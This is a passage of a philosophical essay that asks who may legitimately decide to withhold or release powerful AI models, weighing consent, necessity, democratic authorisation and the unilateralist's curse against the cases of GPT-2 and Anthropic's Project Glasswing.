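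Consent is harder to establish for people who never signed anything. Anthropic announced Glasswing publicly, and most of the world said nothing. Philosophers call silence that counts as agreement tacit consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives A. John Simmons's conditions for it. Everyone must understand that silence means agreement, it must be clear how and when to object, and objecting must not be difficult or leave the objector too much worse off. A hospital patient had no way to object to Anthropic's choice of partners, and could have escaped its effects only by avoiding hospitals that use computers.

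David Hume compared citizens who stay in their country to a man carried onto a ship who stays aboard because the alternative is jumping into a stormy sea. Nobody should take his staying as agreement to obey the captain. Lea Brilmayer's example fits a company even better. The chair of a board can propose a meeting date and treat silence as agreement, but a window washer who makes the same proposal can't, because he has no standing to ask.

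Consent therefore gives a developer authority only over its users. But requiring everyone's consent before a company could withhold a model would be too strict, because by the same standard no company could ever release one.

### Necessity

A developer may also say that somebody had to act and nobody else could. The argument runs:

1. Releasing the model now would probably cause serious harm.
2. No public body can judge the danger and act in time.
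3. The developer can prevent or reduce the harm by restricting the model.
4. The developer may therefore restrict it until a public body can take over.

Someone who smells gas in a block of flats may clear the building without asking the owner. She may not stay on as its manager, or decide which tenants can return according to who pays her. Her authority comes from the emergency and covers only what the emergency requires. The same reasoning yields conditions for a developer:

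- **A time limit.** The second premise will stop being true once a public body is ready. The developer should set a date on which it either hands over the decision or shows publicly why it still cannot.
- **Proportion.** The first premise covers only the dangerous abilities and the people likely to misuse them. If a filter would prevent the harm, the developer has no case for withholding the whole model.
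- **Stated reasons.** Outsiders cannot check any of the premises unless the developer explains them. It can keep an unrepaired flaw secret and still publish how it chooses among applicants.
- **Later review.** An interested party made the decision in a hurry, so someone else must be able to examine and change it afterwards.

The developer must also do nothing to prolong the emergency. For example, a company that lobbies against creating a regulator cannot then use the lack of one to justify making the decision itself.

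Biologists provide a precedent of sorts. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how a large group of American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The microbiologists had tied the pause to a joint discussion of the dangers, and no single laboratory controlled the pause. But they were still making rules for their own field, so the precedent supports a temporary halt better than letting experts write permanent rules.

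One objection is that AI developers create their own emergencies. Platformer described the idea that the only way to protect people from dangerous models is to build them first as a "deeply uncomfortable premise" of Glasswing. But someone who starts a fire should still put it out, and necessity can likewise justify withholding a model without justifying training it. The excuse becomes weaker each time a developer uses it, because a company that expects to build a more dangerous model every few months can ask for a public procedure before the next one is ready.

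Meeting the conditions would not give the company permanent authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws this lesson from Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews Meta's decisions about online posts and gives reasons for its rulings. Such a board can make Meta's use of its power over public debate fairer, but it cannot explain why Meta should have that power. Abiri is writing about whether people accept an authority, but the point also applies to whether the authority has the right to decide, because a good procedure does not show that whoever set it up had the right to do so.

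### Democratic authorisation

People should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them. Releasing or withholding a powerful model can seriously affect the public, so the public should authorise the decision, directly or through its institutions. A developer could still make the choice if a legislature had given it that task and set the limits.

This does not mean that everyone should get the model. Seger and colleagues separate four things that companies call democratising AI: spreading its use, its development, its profits, or its governance. They give priority to shared governance because a public that has it may decide to restrict access, as democracies already do with some medicines. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues recall a 1950s children's science kit that contained uranium. Later restrictions reduced access to uranium,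 but few people would call them undemocratic.

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) gives five objections to bringing more people into more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation does not answer a real demand for legitimacy, overlaps with existing institutions, and uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustice. He also argues that it is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own, and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that inspire it. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

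The objection about resources applies strongly to release decisions, since well-funded groups can attend more hearings than hospital porters can. The objection about overlap is weaker, because no public body in the United States yet has a settled procedure for authorising a release. Himmelreich's alternative would help to fill that gap, so he disagrees with supporters of public control mostly about the means. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions, while accepting that democratising it may have drawbacks.

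Speed is a practical problem for any kind of public control. A national debate about each model could easily outlast the four to seven months that open-weight models take to catch up in hacking. A legislature can avoid this delay by setting rules in advance and leaving an agency to apply them. Seger and colleagues mention the US Food and Drug Administration as a possible template.

Citizens can discuss whether hospitals should come before banks without seeing any unrepaired flaws, so secrecy is less of an obstacle than it seems. Seger and colleagues favour putting such questions to a representative group, chosen partly by lot and briefed by experts. Such a group has a stronger claim to speak for everyone else than people who simply volunteer. Meta has already run a nearly global exercise of this kind.

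National borders are the most difficult problem. A parliament can authorise a company to act on behalf of its own citizens, but Mythos Preview found flaws in software that people use everywhere. If everyone affected should have a vote, the electorate is most of the world. If only people whom the decision coerces should vote, hardly anyone qualifies, because a company that withholds a model forces nobody to do anything. Woodward and Rogoyski offer a partial remedy that needs no global vote, in which governments would encourage developers to keep access open for cybersecurity agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries, even when they restrict it for others. That would protect the interests of foreigners only in allied countries, and it would still give them no vote.

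### Releasing a model is a private decision too

These tests apply equally to a developer that publishes its model. Someone attacked with the help of Moonshot's Kimi K3 never agreed to the release of the model's weights, just as hospitals outside Glasswing never agreed to Anthropic's list. Moonshot's expertise does not give it the right to decide either. If a company has no right to decide alone to withhold a model, because the decision affects outsiders who had no say, then it also has no right to decide alone to release one.

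Publishing a model is as much a private decision as withholding it, which is a problem for critics who treat publication as handing power back to the public. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) concludes that publishing a model spreads influence over AI governance less than it spreads the model's use, development or profits. It adds that private laboratories should probably not make the decision to publish alone. In 2019, OpenAI decided alone to keep the full GPT-2 private, and a small group of researchers then decided alone that everyone should have a copy. Neither had a mandate, and only OpenAI could still reverse its decision.

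A critic can accept that withholding a model and releasing it are alike, and demand outside approval for both. Otherwise the critic needs a relevant difference between them. One possible difference is that a release creates a new danger, whereas withholding leaves people as they were. But this defends withholding only when the company neither shares the model nor uses it much itself, because giving it to some organisations or using it heavily changes other people's position. Another possible difference is that a release lets people decide for themselves, but that is true only of those who download the model, not of the people they go on to harm.

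Reversibility is a better candidate, since a developer can still release a withheld model but cannot recall published weights. This is a good reason to wait when the evidence is evenly balanced and more is coming. It is a weaker reason to delay a hosted release, which the developer can end. Waiting can also do lasting harm, for example if criminals hack a hospital during the delay.

Reversibility also mainly affects which mistake is worse, and making the safer choice does not give a company the right to choose. But reversibility does matter to the argument from necessity. A company that claims to be acting only until a public body can take over has to leave that body something to decide. Withholding a model or releasing it only as a hosted service keeps the decision open, but publishing the weights settles it permanently, so a company can hardly defend publication as a temporary measure.

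### The unilateralist's curse

When several developers can build the same model, a dangerous release becomes more likely, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

In their model, a number of people, N, can each take some action that affects everyone. Each estimates its value to the public and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so anyone may mistake a harmful action for a good one. If p is the chance that one person makes this mistake, the chance that at least one of N people does is

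1 − (1 − p)^N

When several developers can each release a model, whether it gets released depends on the most optimistic one. Suppose that five developers can each release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%.

A shared decision helps because one developer's mistake is no longer enough to release a dangerous model. The table also covers the opposite mistake, with an assumed 10% chance that any given developer wrongly judges a safe model dangerous.

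| Rule for the five developers | Chance that they release a dangerous model | Chance that they withhold a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them can release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one of them can block it | 0.001% | 41% |

Under the last rule, the most pessimistic developer decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed", and cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to share decisions, not a general argument for withholding models. A law that let any one of several agencies block a release would have the same problem, because the most pessimistic agency would decide.

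The figures depend on the developers' mistakes being independent, which is doubtful. Developers hire from one another, read the same research and use similar tests, so a test that misses a danger may mislead all of them. Suppose that all five share a single judgement half of the time, which is wrong in 10% of cases, and otherwise judge independently. The chance that someone releases the dangerous model falls from 41% to about 25%, but the chance that a majority gets it wrong rises from 0.9% to about 5%, so voting still helps, but much less. A panel that includes people with different training and no stake in the industry would help more than another vote among competitors.

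Competition also undermines the assumption that everyone is acting for the common good. A company that expects a rival to release soon may lower its standards, and once one company has released a model, the others can say that holding theirs back achieves little. The companies' mistakes would then be more frequent and more likely to happen together.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot hold a vote could demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of their model, someone deciding alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but if four people are able to act, each should wait for an estimate one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) above zero. Developers could also defer to the group's decision while continuing to disagree with it.

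They also see that the choice of voters matters. If two of three capable parties favour an action and millions of affected people oppose it, a vote among the three would remove the curse but might still be unjust. It would also exclude people who could have built the technology but chose not to because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among leading AI companies would exclude such people too.

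*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support so much deference, and cites Bostrom and colleagues' own doubts. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. They answer that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They add that acting alone may have done good in the past because people were otherwise too obedient. Too much obedience is a less likely problem in an industry that rewards whoever releases first.

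### GPT-2 and Glasswing

OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 from everyone except its research partners. Ownership largely justifies this, because nobody's safety depended on having a text generator. Consent hardly matters when there are so few users. Expertise and service are weak grounds, since OpenAI was unsure whether it was right and found no strong evidence of the misuse it feared. The unilateralist's curse gave OpenAI a reason for caution but also limited what caution could achieve, because the group most willing to publish a copy decided for everyone. That group may not have decided badly, since little harm seems to have followed.

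With Glasswing, Anthropic also chose among outsiders who needed help. Ownership and expertise support its refusal to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, but not its ranking of those who needed protection. Unlike the partners, the people who depended on other companies' software did not consent. Those left out missed a considerable gain in capability. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on an exploit-writing test, while Anthropic's best public model at the time scored 38.1.

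The argument that a developer may decide because its decision serves other people is stronger for Glasswing than for GPT-2, because repairs to shared software protect people who never use the model. It would be stronger still if attacks had fallen, or if Anthropic had shown how it weighed outsiders' interests against its own.

Neither company had democratic authorisation, so each depended heavily on necessity. OpenAI could say that no public body was ready to judge GPT-2, but it had little evidence of serious harm. Anthropic had much better evidence of harm, and although government institutes could test its model, none had a settled procedure for deciding who should get it. The companies met the conditions for temporary authority only in part:

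| Condition | GPT-2, February 2019 | Project Glasswing, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | No end date, but a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months | No end date, but a promise of a public report within 90 days |
| Proportion | Published the smallest version and withheld the others | Withheld the whole model from the public, including its harmless uses, for lack of reliable safeguards |
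| Stated reasons | Listed the misuses it feared, but no threshold for release | Explained the danger, but gave only general reasons for its choice of partners |
| Later review | Published its own report on the decision | Let government testers examine the model, but announced no outside review of whom it had chosen |

OpenAI could easily have met more of these conditions, for example by setting the firm release date Zhang had asked for. Anthropic could have published its selection criteria and let an outsider hear complaints. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments that restrict AI to publish their criteria and procedures, and a company that decides who is protected first has no better reason than a government to keep its own private. In October Anthropic did publish criteria, but only for new applicants.
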